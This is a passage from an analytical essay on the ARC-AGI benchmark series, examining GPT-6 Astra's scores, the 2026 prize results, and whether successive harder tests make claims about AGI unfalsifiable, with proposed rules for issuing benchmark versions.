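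The games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic, meaning that the same move in the same position always has the same effect, so a player who has worked out a rule can rely on it. Each level also has a fixed condition for winning. Outside the games, chance and other people interfere with plans, and often nobody has decided what counts as success. These are good reasons not to treat ARC-AGI-3 as a test of everything people can do. The same reasons applied in March, when the makers knew what kind of games they had built and could have listed these limits beside the headline scores.

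The makers' definition of AGI covers both the range of skills a system can acquire and how efficiently it acquires them. Astra's result bears on efficiency, because with its own company's memory features it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on nearly every level. The makers' refusal therefore has to be based on the range of skills, and all the limits they listed concern range. But they did not name any skill that people have and Astra lacks. ARC Prize wrote in its post that Astra's progress "helps clarify which AI capabilities are out of reach", without naming those capabilities.

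The omission matters because of the stopping rule, under which AGI has not arrived while the makers can still find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. They had such tasks when they previewed ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, but in September 2026 they had none to show, at least for Astra with its memory features switched on. Knoop's phrase about lacking evidence fits this situation, because stating outright that Astra was not AGI would have required an example of such a task.

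The makers also did not use cost as an argument against calling Astra AGI, although in 2024 they had called efficiency critical to the definition of AGI. Their post estimates that the electricity equivalent of a human brain's energy use costs 0.067 cents per game, while Astra's best run cost about $342 per game. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's price covers much more than electricity.

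### Chollet brings his forecast forward

Two days after the launch, Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), citing The Decoder, reported that Chollet now expected AGI sooner than before and had called progress "twice as fast" as he had predicted. The article gives no new date, so the size of the change is unclear.

Chollet's response to Astra's score counts against the charge that he dismisses every success. He treated the score as evidence about AGI, when he could have said that Astra had merely learned to play grid games. He had likewise treated o3's score in December 2024 as evidence that a model could adapt to new tasks. Both times he revised his opinion as someone who trusted the benchmark would.

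The moving-goalposts charge, though, is about what will count as AGI rather than when it will arrive. Someone could keep bringing their forecast forward and still reject each candidate when it appeared. Chollet's revision shows that results affect his expectations, but not which result would make him say that AGI is here.

### Other judges and other definitions

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, went further than Brockman and posted on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, replied within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Huang had a commercial interest in the announcement because Nvidia is a major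 partner of OpenAI and sells the hardware AI companies depend on.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was kinder to Astra than to Huang. He called its success on ARC-AGI "great and impressive", but not proof of AGI "despite the name of the task". He expected it to do best where answers can be checked, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra had written such models of the games in its notes. He wanted to know how robust this ability is. The benchmark's makers share some of the blame for the misunderstanding that success on it proves AGI, since they put "AGI" in its name.

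Forrester, a research and consulting firm, accused Marcus and other independent judges of "moving the goalposts of AGI out toward superintelligence". It complained that Marcus had helped develop one definition of AGI, then argued from a bet's ten requirements, several of which look superhuman. Forrester's own criteria, published in August 2025, require software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. They divide AGI into four stages, the first of which is "competent".

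Writing the criteria down a year ahead was good practice, but Forrester applied them generously. Forrester itself says that Astra only just crosses the threshold for two of the three abilities. Astra's learning "dies with the run", and current models are unreliable at the kind of collaboration required. Forrester, which was promoting its report to clients, also set a lower standard for AGI than many people would. Its first stage only requires a system to work "within a specific domain under close supervision", and many people would not call such a system general at all. If they refuse to call Astra AGI, they have not necessarily raised their standard.

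It also misdescribed some of its best evidence. Forrester said that Astra scored 62.7% with the makers' harness and wrote its own software libraries while playing. But the makers saw Astra build such tools in a separate set-up called PRO-LONG, where it could run code. In a maze game with guards, for example, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added the rules of combat, and later modelled how the patrols moved. The makers cautioned against comparing those runs with the human results, because human testers had no code interpreter.

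Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence and that he doubted any single test for AGI would ever exist. He also promised to eat his hat if nobody could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He did not name one, but such tasks are the kind of evidence that counts under the stopping rule set by the benchmark's makers. If a thorough search found none, both Walsh and the makers would have to reconsider.

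Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thought testing could not settle the dispute until people agreed on a definition. She said AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She pointed out that OpenAI has used at least two definitions. Its charter describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while elsewhere it has referred to systems "generally smarter than humans". The first definition depends on what labour markets reward, and the second doesn't specify which humans, or smarter at what.

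OpenAI's leaders were no more consistent about whether AGI matters. In August, Altman estimated that the company would declare AGI internally by December, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). On a podcast recorded before Brockman's briefing, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring it would have no significance, though he also thought it was "sort of" here. Walsh agreed about the marketing, but noted that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. A company that can choose among definitions, and decide when to announce that it has met one, has more freedom to move the goalposts than the makers of a benchmark with published scores.

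ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether Astra met the definition in OpenAI's charter, because winning abstract games is not economically valuable work. OpenAI has a test of professional tasks, GDPval, but the news site EconoTimes noted in October that the company had reported no GDPval result for Astra. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra's rating fell by about 80 Elo points on a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 80 points below another loses about 61% of direct comparisons with it. Astra gained a similar amount on a test of long projects, and its overall score on the firm's Intelligence Index was 61, the same as that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Another index, by the research group Epoch AI, put Astra clearly first. These mixed results are a poor basis for announcing AGI under OpenAI's own definition, though they don't rule it out under every definition.

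### The Grand Prize is won

During this argument, the open competition continued on terms that favoured contestants. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* kept the 2026 target at 85% of the private tasks, the same as in 2025, but the makers had promised the Grand Prize to the top score even if nobody reached that target.

The promise proved unnecessary. Faisal reports that four teams had passed 85% when ARC Prize released the results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes his award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The four teams also shared a $150,000 bonus. All the winning programs are open source and can run offline.

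| | ARC-AGI-2 contest | ARC-AGI-3 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | Fields Model (Yi-Chia Chen) | Tufa Labs |
| Winning score | 91.25% | 72.56% |
| Second place | Tufa Labs | Fields Model |
| Grand Prize | Awarded | $700,000, unclaimed |

In 2025 the makers had moved the 85% mark to harder puzzles before any entry met it. This time they kept the same puzzles and mark for a second year, and paid the prize when an entry reached it. The field had also grown. ARC Prize counted 1,455 teams and 90 papers in 2025, while the two contests of 2026 drew 8,466 teams and 708 papers.

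Chen's result supports the makers' view that passing ARC-AGI-2 is not enough for AGI. A program that runs offline within a contest's computing limits can now do better than the average person did on these puzzles, yet few people would expect it to do an office job. An even simpler system, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program without a neural network that scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks, at $0.000035 per task. These small systems confirm that scale was not the only way to make progress, but they also weaken the case for treating a high score as a sign of general intelligence.

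The ARC-AGI-3 contest may soon raise the same question about the games. Tufa Labs' score of 72.56% is well above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester, although that estimate came from the public games. GPT-6.2 Astra had already achieved a perfect score with its provider's memory features.

### ARC-AGI-4 and the "invention gap"

ARC Prize aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks require a solver to create new ideas, not just apply known ones, to address what the organisers call the "invention gap". This fits the September post, in which the makers said they were exploring how to evaluate "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system builds a better version of itself, which then does the same. Case and Danger also describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation.

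The makers' interest in open-ended problems predates Astra's win and goes back to Chollet's 2019 paper. But every earlier version also had to be something ordinary people could do. In January 2026, ARC Prize still stressed that people with no prior training could solve every ARC-AGI-2 task. It described the ARC-AGI-3 games as "easy (and even fun) for humans" when it awarded the first milestone prize of the 2026 contest. The makers had already stretched the word "easy", since most recorded plays of the public games ended without a complete solution. Still, they had tested the games on about 500 members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles.

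Whether a test of invention can keep this condition depends on how new the ideas have to be. Nearly everyone has ideas that are new to them, such as wedging a door open with a shoe for the first time. But ideas that are new to the world, such as a theorem or a new kind of engine, usually come from a few people with years of training.

A test of everyday invention would keep ARC-AGI's founding condition, but its makers would have to find tasks that the best current models fail and show that ordinary people can do them. Finding such tasks would be difficult because Astra has already improvised a notation for its notes and written software for games it had never seen, which looks a lot like everyday invention.

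If the test requires ideas that are new to the world, most people will fail it too. On some problems of that sort, AI is already far ahead of the average person. Astra solved two of the 68 open mathematical problems in a benchmark released around its launch, and in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees such results as AI working exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. On this view, AI still can't come up with the problems or the concepts itself. That is a real distinction, but calling a proof of the Riemann hypothesis exhaustive work seems to understate the achievement, much as it would to say that Deep Blue only searched through chess moves. Very few people can come up with such problems or concepts either.

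Recursive self-improvement is even further from the founding condition, because an ordinary person cannot build a better AI system, and asking people to improve themselves would be a different task. A benchmark for recursive self-improvement could be valuable, especially to anyone worried about how fast AI will progress, but it would have no obvious human baseline.

Scoring will also be harder. A grid puzzle has one correct output, and a game records how many moves the player made. A new idea has no answer key, so the makers will need either judges or a measurable goal, such as designing the strongest bridge from a fixed set of parts. Judges can disagree about what is new. A measurable goal avoids this, but it turns part of invention back into a search for a higher score, which AI systems have become very good at.

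The makers' definition of AGI allows either kind of test, because "any skill a human can" acquire might mean any skill a typical person can learn or any skill some human has mastered. The stopping rule is narrower, since it refers to tasks that are easy for "regular humans". If regular humans can't do the tasks in ARC-AGI-4, a low AI score would measure the distance between AI and the most inventive people, not a remaining gap between AI and regular humans. The makers couldn't then use it to argue that AGI has yet to arrive, and Forrester's complaint about judges who push AGI towards superintelligence would apply to them.

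## Whether a series of harder tests makes AGI unfalsifiable

Critics who call AGI unfalsifiable mean that the makers can answer any success with another test. The stopping rule of December 2024 makes this complaint possible to check, because it ties AGI to one kind of evidence: tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI. AGI arrives when the makers can find no more of them. For any particular system, the rule gives two opposite claims different logical forms:

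- "This system is AGI" means that it can do every task that is easy for people.
- "This system is not AGI" means that there is at least one task that is easy for people and that the system can't do.

The claim that a system is AGI is falsifiable, because a single easy task that the system fails would refute it. Such a failure would also prove the claim that the system is not AGI, but no number of successes could refute that claim, because the system might still fail an easy task that nobody has thought of yet.

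The critics are right that the claim "AGI has not arrived" is unfalsifiable, but wrong to say the same of the claim "AGI has arrived". Karl Popper, the philosopher who proposed falsifiability as the mark of a scientific theory, made the same point about claims that something exists. Failing to find a black swan can't refute "there is a black swan somewhere", because no search covers everywhere, though searching one lake can refute "there is a black swan on this lake today".

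For most of the series' history this worry was only theoretical, because the makers had tasks to point to. That changed in September 2026, when Astra nearly saturated the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. That spring, the paper *ARC-AGI-3* had described it as the only unsaturated benchmark of general agentic intelligence its makers knew of. Until ARC-AGI-4 comes out, the claim that the best systems are not AGI rests on an expectation that somebody will find a suitable task. That expectation may be correct, but no result in the meantime could count against it.

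### A search with a limit

To make the claim testable, the makers would have to say in advance how far they would look before giving up. They would need to specify where the tasks come from, how many people must find a task easy, and how many failures they would allow.

The literal rule allows no failures, which is too strict because people would not pass either. On a set of 1,000 tasks, each of which 95% of people can do, the average person will fail 50, so the rule would deny general intelligence to almost everybody. A sensible rule would let a system fail about as often as a typical person.

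The source of the tasks matters because the makers' definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire. Taken literally, that includes tying shoelaces, which a chatbot can't do without hands. If physical tasks count, this example is enough to show that a chatbot isn't AGI, without any grid puzzles. The rule should say so if it covers only tasks on a screen.

Defining a pool of tasks makes it possible to calculate how much a run of successes proves. If a system would fail a share *p* of the pool, its chance of passing *n* randomly chosen tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is below 5% when *p* is more than about 3/*n*. A system that passes 300 random tasks therefore probably fails less than 1% of the pool. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on 55 semi-private games would only put its failure rate below about 5% on the kind of games that the makers' studio builds.

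However, the makers look for weaknesses rather than picking tasks at random. If they searched hard and found none, that would be stronger evidence than the same result from a random sample of the same size. As an example of a hard search, the makers of ARC-AGI-3 tried out 414 candidate games on 486 people. They could announce, for example, that they will test 400 new tasks on the public and accept that the gap has closed if the best system does as well as a typical person on those that nine in ten people can solve. These numbers are arbitrary, and somebody who expects more of AGI could reject them. But the makers could turn out to be wrong under a rule like this, which is impossible if the search has no end.

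### Changes that protect a theory

Popper also thought that when a prediction fails, scientists should refuse to protect the theory with a change that nobody can test. He called such changes ad hoc. In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it had to be. In 1846, observers found Neptune very close to that position. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. If they had then declared Vulcan invisible, that change would have been ad hoc, because nobody could have tested it.

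In Popper's sense, "ad hoc" describes a change to a theory. The term can apply to the claims that the makers attached to the ARC-AGI series, but not to the release of a new benchmark such as ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3.

Chollet had long doubted that LLMs could adapt to anything truly new. When o3 did adapt, he argued that it was more than an LLM. This resembles explaining the failure to find the planet Vulcan by declaring it invisible, especially as he was guessing how o3 worked. His guess remains unconfirmed. But his position also implied a testable prediction, that models without extended reasoning would keep failing the old puzzles however large they became. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newest such models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so the distinction he drew has held up.

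The makers did worse with the claim that ARC-AGI measures general intelligence. In January 2025, Chollet said that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows rather little about how intelligent a system is. That claim is weaker than his original one, so it is harder to refute. Weakening a claim after bad news is fine as long as one stops making the stronger one. Yet later that year ARC Prize still said on its website that the benchmark "measures general intelligence through skill acquisition efficiency". The page was promoting ARC-AGI-2, but the claim was about ARC-AGI as a whole.

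The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper's standard was too harsh on individual theories. Every theory runs into failures, and scientists are often right to stick with a promising one for a while. He proposed judging the whole series of revisions to a theory. A research programme is progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some predictions come true. It is degenerating if its revisions only explain away what has already happened.

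The central idea of the ARC-AGI programme is that intelligence means learning efficiently, and that developers can't get it just by training a system on more examples. The makers correctly forecast that o3 would do badly on ARC-AGI-2, but this supports the idea less than it seems to, because they also decided how hard the test would be. Even outsiders could make such forecasts. *The Moving Target*, a blog post written a week before ARC-AGI-3 came out, predicted that leading models would score much lower on it than on ARC-AGI-2 and then climb rapidly over the following year.

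The makers took a bigger risk in expecting AI to need many more moves than people, an expectation ARC Prize later disclosed. Astra proved them wrong within six months. They deserve credit for reporting this, but the failed prediction was about efficiency, which their theory treats as central to intelligence.

*ARC-AGI-3* also argued that reasoning models can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. It called the models' limited ability to deal with new fields "a key argument why they fall short of AGI". Astra then mastered dozens of games it had not seen before. The makers' September post did not return to this argument and instead discussed the games' closed-ended goals.

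The makers could still defend the theory. A player can tell when it has finished a level, so the games give exact feedback, and a company could build thousands of similar games and train a model on them. If the makers said only this, it would be an excuse. But the theory also implies that AI will keep failing where nobody can define a correct answer, and a test of invention might show whether that is true. The programme would be progressive in Lakatos's sense if the makers published a definite forecast for ARC-AGI-4 before testing any models and the forecast came true.

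Lakatos never said how long a degenerating programme may go on before scientists should abandon it. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard without a time limit has no practical force, because a programme's defenders can always say it is about to recover. The same objection applies to the benchmark makers' stopping rule, which also has no time limit.

### Tests made from failures

The low scores at each launch are the most striking evidence that a gap remains, but they are a poor measure of its size. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks people find easy, and model A can do 950. If somebody makes a new test from the 50 tasks A fails, A will score 0%. Model B can do everything A can and fails only 10 of the 50, so it scores 80%. Somebody then makes another test from B's 10 failures, and model C fails only two.

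| | All 1,000 tasks | Test made from A's 50 failures | Test made from B's 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 99% | 80% | 0% |
| Model C | 99.8% | 96% | 80% |

A could do nearly everything from the start, and the two later models together improved the overall success rate by less than five percentage points, but anyone who saw only the new tests would think that AI had twice gone from helpless to competent. The new tests do measure real progress, because B eliminated 80% of the failures that remained. But a score of 0% on a test made up of a model's failures doesn't show how many tasks the model fails overall. A would also have scored 0% on such a test if it had been able to do only 50 of the 1,000 tasks.

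A person who can do 950 of the 1,000 tasks would also score 0% if the same procedure produced a test of the 50 they got wrong.

Such a test also doesn't measure declines in ability. If B could no longer do 30 of the tasks A could do, its overall rate would be 96%, but it would still score 80% on the new test.

Some failures are also bad luck. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists which public ARC-AGI-2 tasks the model solved at three levels of reasoning effort. Of the first 30 tasks, the model failed 12 at maximum effort but solved three of those 12 at the next level down. On a test made from those 12 tasks, the model would score 0% at maximum effort and 25% at the lower level, even though it scores higher at maximum effort on the semi-private set, 61.4% against 56.0%. Some of the improvement on a test made from failures would therefore appear even if the same model were run again.

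### How far the makers selected for failure

The makers did not build any version of ARC-AGI this way, but they came closest with ARC-AGI-2. Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, when no AI system could solve many of its tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, the makers removed every task that an entry had solved in the 2020 contest and designed new ones around the weaknesses of reasoning models. They also used both human and AI results to make the three evaluation sets equally difficult. They don't report discarding any new tasks because a leading model had solved them.

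A designer who knows what is difficult for AI can have a similar effect without discarding any tasks, by never proposing ones that would be easy for AI. Nobody can measure how strong this effect was, because there is no record of the tasks the designers decided not to make.

Chollet and colleagues also selected tasks by how hard people found them, moving those that most testers solved easily into the public training set, which does not count towards a model's score. This made sense for a test meant to separate strong systems, but the stopping rule is about tasks that are easy for regular people, and the tasks they moved were the clearest examples. A system's score on the remaining tasks is little evidence of how many of the easiest ones it could do.

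For ARC-AGI-3, the makers kept games that at least two people could finish and that random play could hardly ever win. They do not report choosing games because leading models failed them, and they made the first level of each game easy for both people and AI. The launch scores of under 1% are therefore better evidence of a general weakness than the 0% in the example above. But early AI tests and outside teams did influence the design, and the scoring rule and standard harness also kept the scores low.

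### How long each version lasted

If the gap between people and AI is closing, new versions should become harder to make and quicker to beat. Each version has lasted less time than the one before.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | November 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| High score | 75.7% and 87.5%, December 2024 | 84.6%, February 2026 | 98.6% and 99.9%, September 2026 |
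| Time taken | About five years | Eleven months | Just over five months |
| System | Unreleased preview of o3 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's memory features |
| 85% in the offline contest | Not reached in five years | Reached within about 20 months | Not reached after eight months |

The comparison depends on what counts as a high score. The 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 came from a run that far exceeded the makers' cost limit. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think's 84.6% cost $13.62 a task. Astra's 99.9% cost about $342 a game. Offline contestants had a much tighter budget, at $50 for all 120 tasks on ARC-AGI-2. Under contest rules, ARC-AGI-2 lasted nearly twice the eleven months shown in the table.

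The choice of harness matters even more for ARC-AGI-3 than for the grid puzzles, because a model can solve a grid puzzle in a single reply and does not have to remember its earlier moves. With the standard harness, the best ARC-AGI-3 score reported in December was 81.2%, still below 85%. If no system reaches 85% by late February 2027, ARC-AGI-3 will have lasted longer than ARC-AGI-2 on that measure.

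Time since release also reflects how far ahead of AI a test was when it came out. For most of ARC-AGI-1's five years, language models scored close to zero. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 5%, and the o3 preview reached 75.7% seven months later. On ARC-AGI-2, the rise from about 3% to 84.6% took ten months. So ARC-AGI-2 lasted longer than ARC-AGI-1 when measured from the start of the climb. Scores still rose by far the fastest on ARC-AGI-3, even with the standard harness, on which OpenAI's best score went from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September 2026.

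A smaller gap is only one possible reason for this. AI progress in general may have sped up, or companies may be putting more work into ARC-AGI itself. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* favours the last explanation, arguing that AI labs now tune their systems to ARC's "specific logic". Interest in the tests has certainly grown, from 913 teams in the 2020 contest to 8,466 across the two contests of 2026. If companies now train on thousands of similar puzzles as soon as a new format appears, AI will beat each version quickly even if it is no better at handling unfamiliar problems.

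Still, the makers can't issue new versions at will, though critics sometimes suggest they can. They worked on ARC-AGI-2 for more than three years, and ARC-AGI-3 took at least eight months from the preview contest to release. If systems keep beating tests faster than the makers can build them, the periods without an unbeaten test will get longer, and the claim that AGI has not arrived will be harder to defend.

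### The same systems on different versions

Testing one system on several versions shows how much of its ability carries over.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry of the 2024 contest | 56.0% | 2.5% | 96% |
| o3 as released, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% | 95% |
| Vakde's small transformer | 44% | 7% | 84% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% | 82% |
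| DeepSeek V4 Flash, low effort | 84.0% | 46.0% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, maximum effort | 89.0% | 61.4% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 77.1% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | 84.6% | 12% |

The third row comes from *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, for which Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches, reports that all kinds of system do two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and concludes that they share fundamental limitations in combining rules. The table doesn't support this. The released o3 did 18 times worse on ARC-AGI-2, while Gemini 3 Deep Think did only 1.1 times worse, a result the survey includes. The limitation is probably not fundamental if it nearly disappears in the best model.

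The survey's figures for contest entries also understate how badly the older methods did. The 70% drop it reports for the 2024 winners is between their 2024 entry and a new one from 2025. When Chollet and colleagues ran the 2024 program on ARC-AGI-2, it scored 2.5%, so most of the new entry's 16.5% came from another year of work.

These results support the makers' decision to replace ARC-AGI-1. Systems that scored about 55% on the old puzzles could still do poorly on the new ones, even though the format and basic concepts were the same. If those systems had learned to reason about grids as people do, they should have kept more of their ability when the rules became more complicated, since people's average accuracy fell by only about four percentage points.

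But the results also fit the critics' suspicion that the makers aimed ARC-AGI-2 at the systems of its day. With its larger computing budget, the o3 preview scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and the makers estimated that it would get at most 15–20% on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek V4 Flash at low effort scored slightly lower on ARC-AGI-1, at 84.0%, but got 46.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Something other than the ability ARC-AGI-1 measures must explain this difference. ARC-AGI-2 may have been unusually hard for o3 because its makers had studied models like o3. DeepSeek V4 Flash also came out 16 months after ARC-AGI-2, so its developers could have trained it on the public tasks and imitations of them. Both explanations are plausible, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

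Scores fell more steeply from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 68.8% and 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles, but both scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3's games. The survey gives 13% as the best result on ARC-AGI-3, but that came from a program trained to play the six preview games, not from any of the models that did well on the puzzles. The games clearly required something that the puzzles did not. This was partly an ability to cope with the standard harness, since OpenAI later tripled one model's score on the public games by changing two settings. By November, GPT-6.2 was scoring above 95% on all three versions, so the difference between the games and the puzzles no longer had much effect on the best model's scores.

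### What a pass is worth

The makers' best answer to the charge of moving the goalposts is that a system can meet a necessary condition for AGI without being AGI. This is logically sound. A pilot must pass an eyesight test, but passing doesn't qualify them to fly, and an examiner who then tests their flying hasn't changed the rules. Similarly, each version of ARC-AGI can rule systems out without being able to establish that one is AGI.

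A pass can still be evidence of AGI. If an AGI would certainly pass, the probability that a system is AGI after it passes equals the earlier probability that it was AGI divided by the earlier probability that it would pass. Someone who gave a system a 10% chance of being AGI and a 20% chance of passing should now put the chance of AGI at 50%. If they had given it an 80% chance of passing, the figure would rise only to 12.5%. A pass is therefore stronger evidence for people who thought it less likely. Chollet had predicted that AI would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, so he could consistently say that Astra was not AGI. That position is much harder to defend for anyone who had treated the games as almost impossible without AGI.

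The critics' best answer is that the makers put "AGI" in the name of their test and described it as a measure of general intelligence, whereas nobody calls an eyesight test a measure of flying ability. The makers spent years encouraging the mistaken inference that a system that passes the test must be AGI. On Hacker News, for example, intenex thought the standard harness was unfair and concluded that a model and harness which together saturate the benchmark must be "effectively AGI", at least in the sense of passing that test.

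The makers can also say that the goal has always been human ability and that each version only tests another part of it. That holds as long as regular people find the tasks easy. In January 2025, ARC Prize contrasted its work with benchmarks made of "superhuman exam questions" and said it was interested in a gap in "basic human capability". But most testers can't finish some of the public games in ARC-AGI-3. Such games are doubtful tests of basic human capability, and a system that failed one would not clearly fall short of the makers' goal.

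## How new versions of a benchmark should be issued

Designers have to replace a benchmark once it is saturated, but ARC-AGI's makers could have avoided much of the argument about their replacements by settling a few things in writing before each launch. I would reduce these to seven rules:

1. Announce what will trigger a replacement. Otherwise critics will suspect that the designers bring out a new test whenever AI passes the old one.
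2. State beforehand what a given score will and will not show. An explanation that comes after the result is hard to tell from an excuse.
3. Keep testing new systems on the old version, so that people can compare them with earlier systems and notice any loss of ability.
4. Include some old tasks in the new version, to show how much harder the new tasks are.
5. Fix how to compute the human baseline, so that "human level" means the same thing each time.
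6. Publish how the tasks were chosen. A low score means less if the designers picked tasks because AI failed them.
7. Give every change of harness or scoring its own version number. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can matter.

### Deciding when to replace a test

People usually judge by eye whether a benchmark is saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a formula. They take the gap between the best model's score and the fifth best, and divide it by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance alone could produce. If the result is *R*, then

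saturation index = exp(−*R*²).

An index near 0 means the test still separates the leading models, and an index near 1 means it doesn't. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more high. They use the square root of the number of tasks when they estimate the error, so that huge benchmarks don't dominate their results. On a test of 120 tasks, a best score of 85% and a fifth-best score of 55% give an index of about 0.07, while scores of 98% and 95% give about 0.86. Of the 60 language benchmarks they studied, 29 had high or very high saturation. They recommend writing the procedure for revising or retiring a benchmark while it is still being designed.

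ARC-AGI-2 would probably not have met a trigger of this kind by March 2026, when ARC-AGI-3 came out. Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 68.8%, so leading models still differed clearly in their scores.

ARC Prize instead follows a schedule, promising in its testing policy to release new versions of ARC-AGI "on a roughly annual basis" because tasks sent to companies' servers may gradually leak. A schedule is a good answer to the suspicion that the makers time each release to deny AI a pass, since the date doesn't depend on anyone's score. The current policy mentions Astra, however, so it is better evidence that ARC Prize gave advance notice of ARC-AGI-4 than of the earlier versions. A schedule can also leave a gap, as it has between Astra's result and the planned launch of ARC-AGI-4. ARC Prize could promise a new version after a year or once the saturation index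 reaches 0.7, whichever comes first.

If high scores triggered a new version, companies could game the trigger. A company that had trained its models heavily on ARC-style puzzles would gain from keeping them in use, while a rival that did badly would want them retired. A company might also tune a model to set off the trigger, then advertise that it had retired the benchmark. Requiring high scores from several companies would make this harder. The benchmark's makers also promise to publish results for the unreleased models they test within 30 days of public release, which limits a company's ability to hide an inconvenient score.

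*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) favours flexible guidance that builds up through precedent, like case law. Its reasons for retiring a test include saturation, memorisation, statistical bias and errors in the answers. Designers need judgement for the last three, because they can't list in advance every flaw that somebody might find. But saturation is easy to define in advance, and the designers' discretion over it causes the most suspicion.

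### Saying what a score will show

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news, because top scores on a valid test of a clearly defined ability may mean that AI has mastered that ability. Designers should therefore say which ability they will credit AI with if it passes, and what they will not conclude.

For ARC-AGI-3, the makers could have written in March 2026: "If a system matches our human baseline, we will conclude that it can explore and plan in games with fixed rules and goals about as efficiently as people who finish them. We will not conclude that it is AGI, because the games don't test open-ended problems." They could also have published how efficient they expected AI to be and what they would give up if they were wrong, with embarrassment as the only risk.

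Any such statement should be cautious about exact percentages. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that rankings of models carry over from one data set to another but absolute scores do not. He makes this argument in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which has the same title as his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025).

His main evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for labelling photographs. Recht et al. (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but improvements on the old test set corresponded to larger ones on the new set. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, not that people had tuned their models to the old ones. *ImageNot* (2024) went further, using a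 data set deliberately unlike ImageNet. The main ImageNet-era model designs, trained on it from scratch, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

If the same holds for ARC-AGI, it is safer to claim that one model beats another than to claim that AI has reached human level. The dispute about AGI depends on claims about human level.

Hardt warns, however, that even rankings have become less reliable for language models, because nobody outside a company knows how much its model has practised. He compares a well-practised model to a weaker student who has prepared better for an exam. He proposes training every model on the same practice material before the test. This conflicts with the ARC-AGI makers' aim of testing systems that have not prepared, but they can't stop companies from preparing, so it may be fairer to compare models that have prepared equally. The difficulty is that companies would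 have to let outsiders train their closed models. The introduction to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarises Hardt's view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

### Linking versions with the Rasch model

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) reports that at least one family of models had reached 80% on nearly every pre-2025 benchmark the paper covers, and that scores often fall when a harder benchmark appears. The reason for a drop isn't always clear, since the new tasks may be more difficult or leaked tasks may have inflated the old scores.

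Exam designers often separate the difficulty of a test from the ability of the people taking it with a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It places abilities and difficulties on one scale:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).
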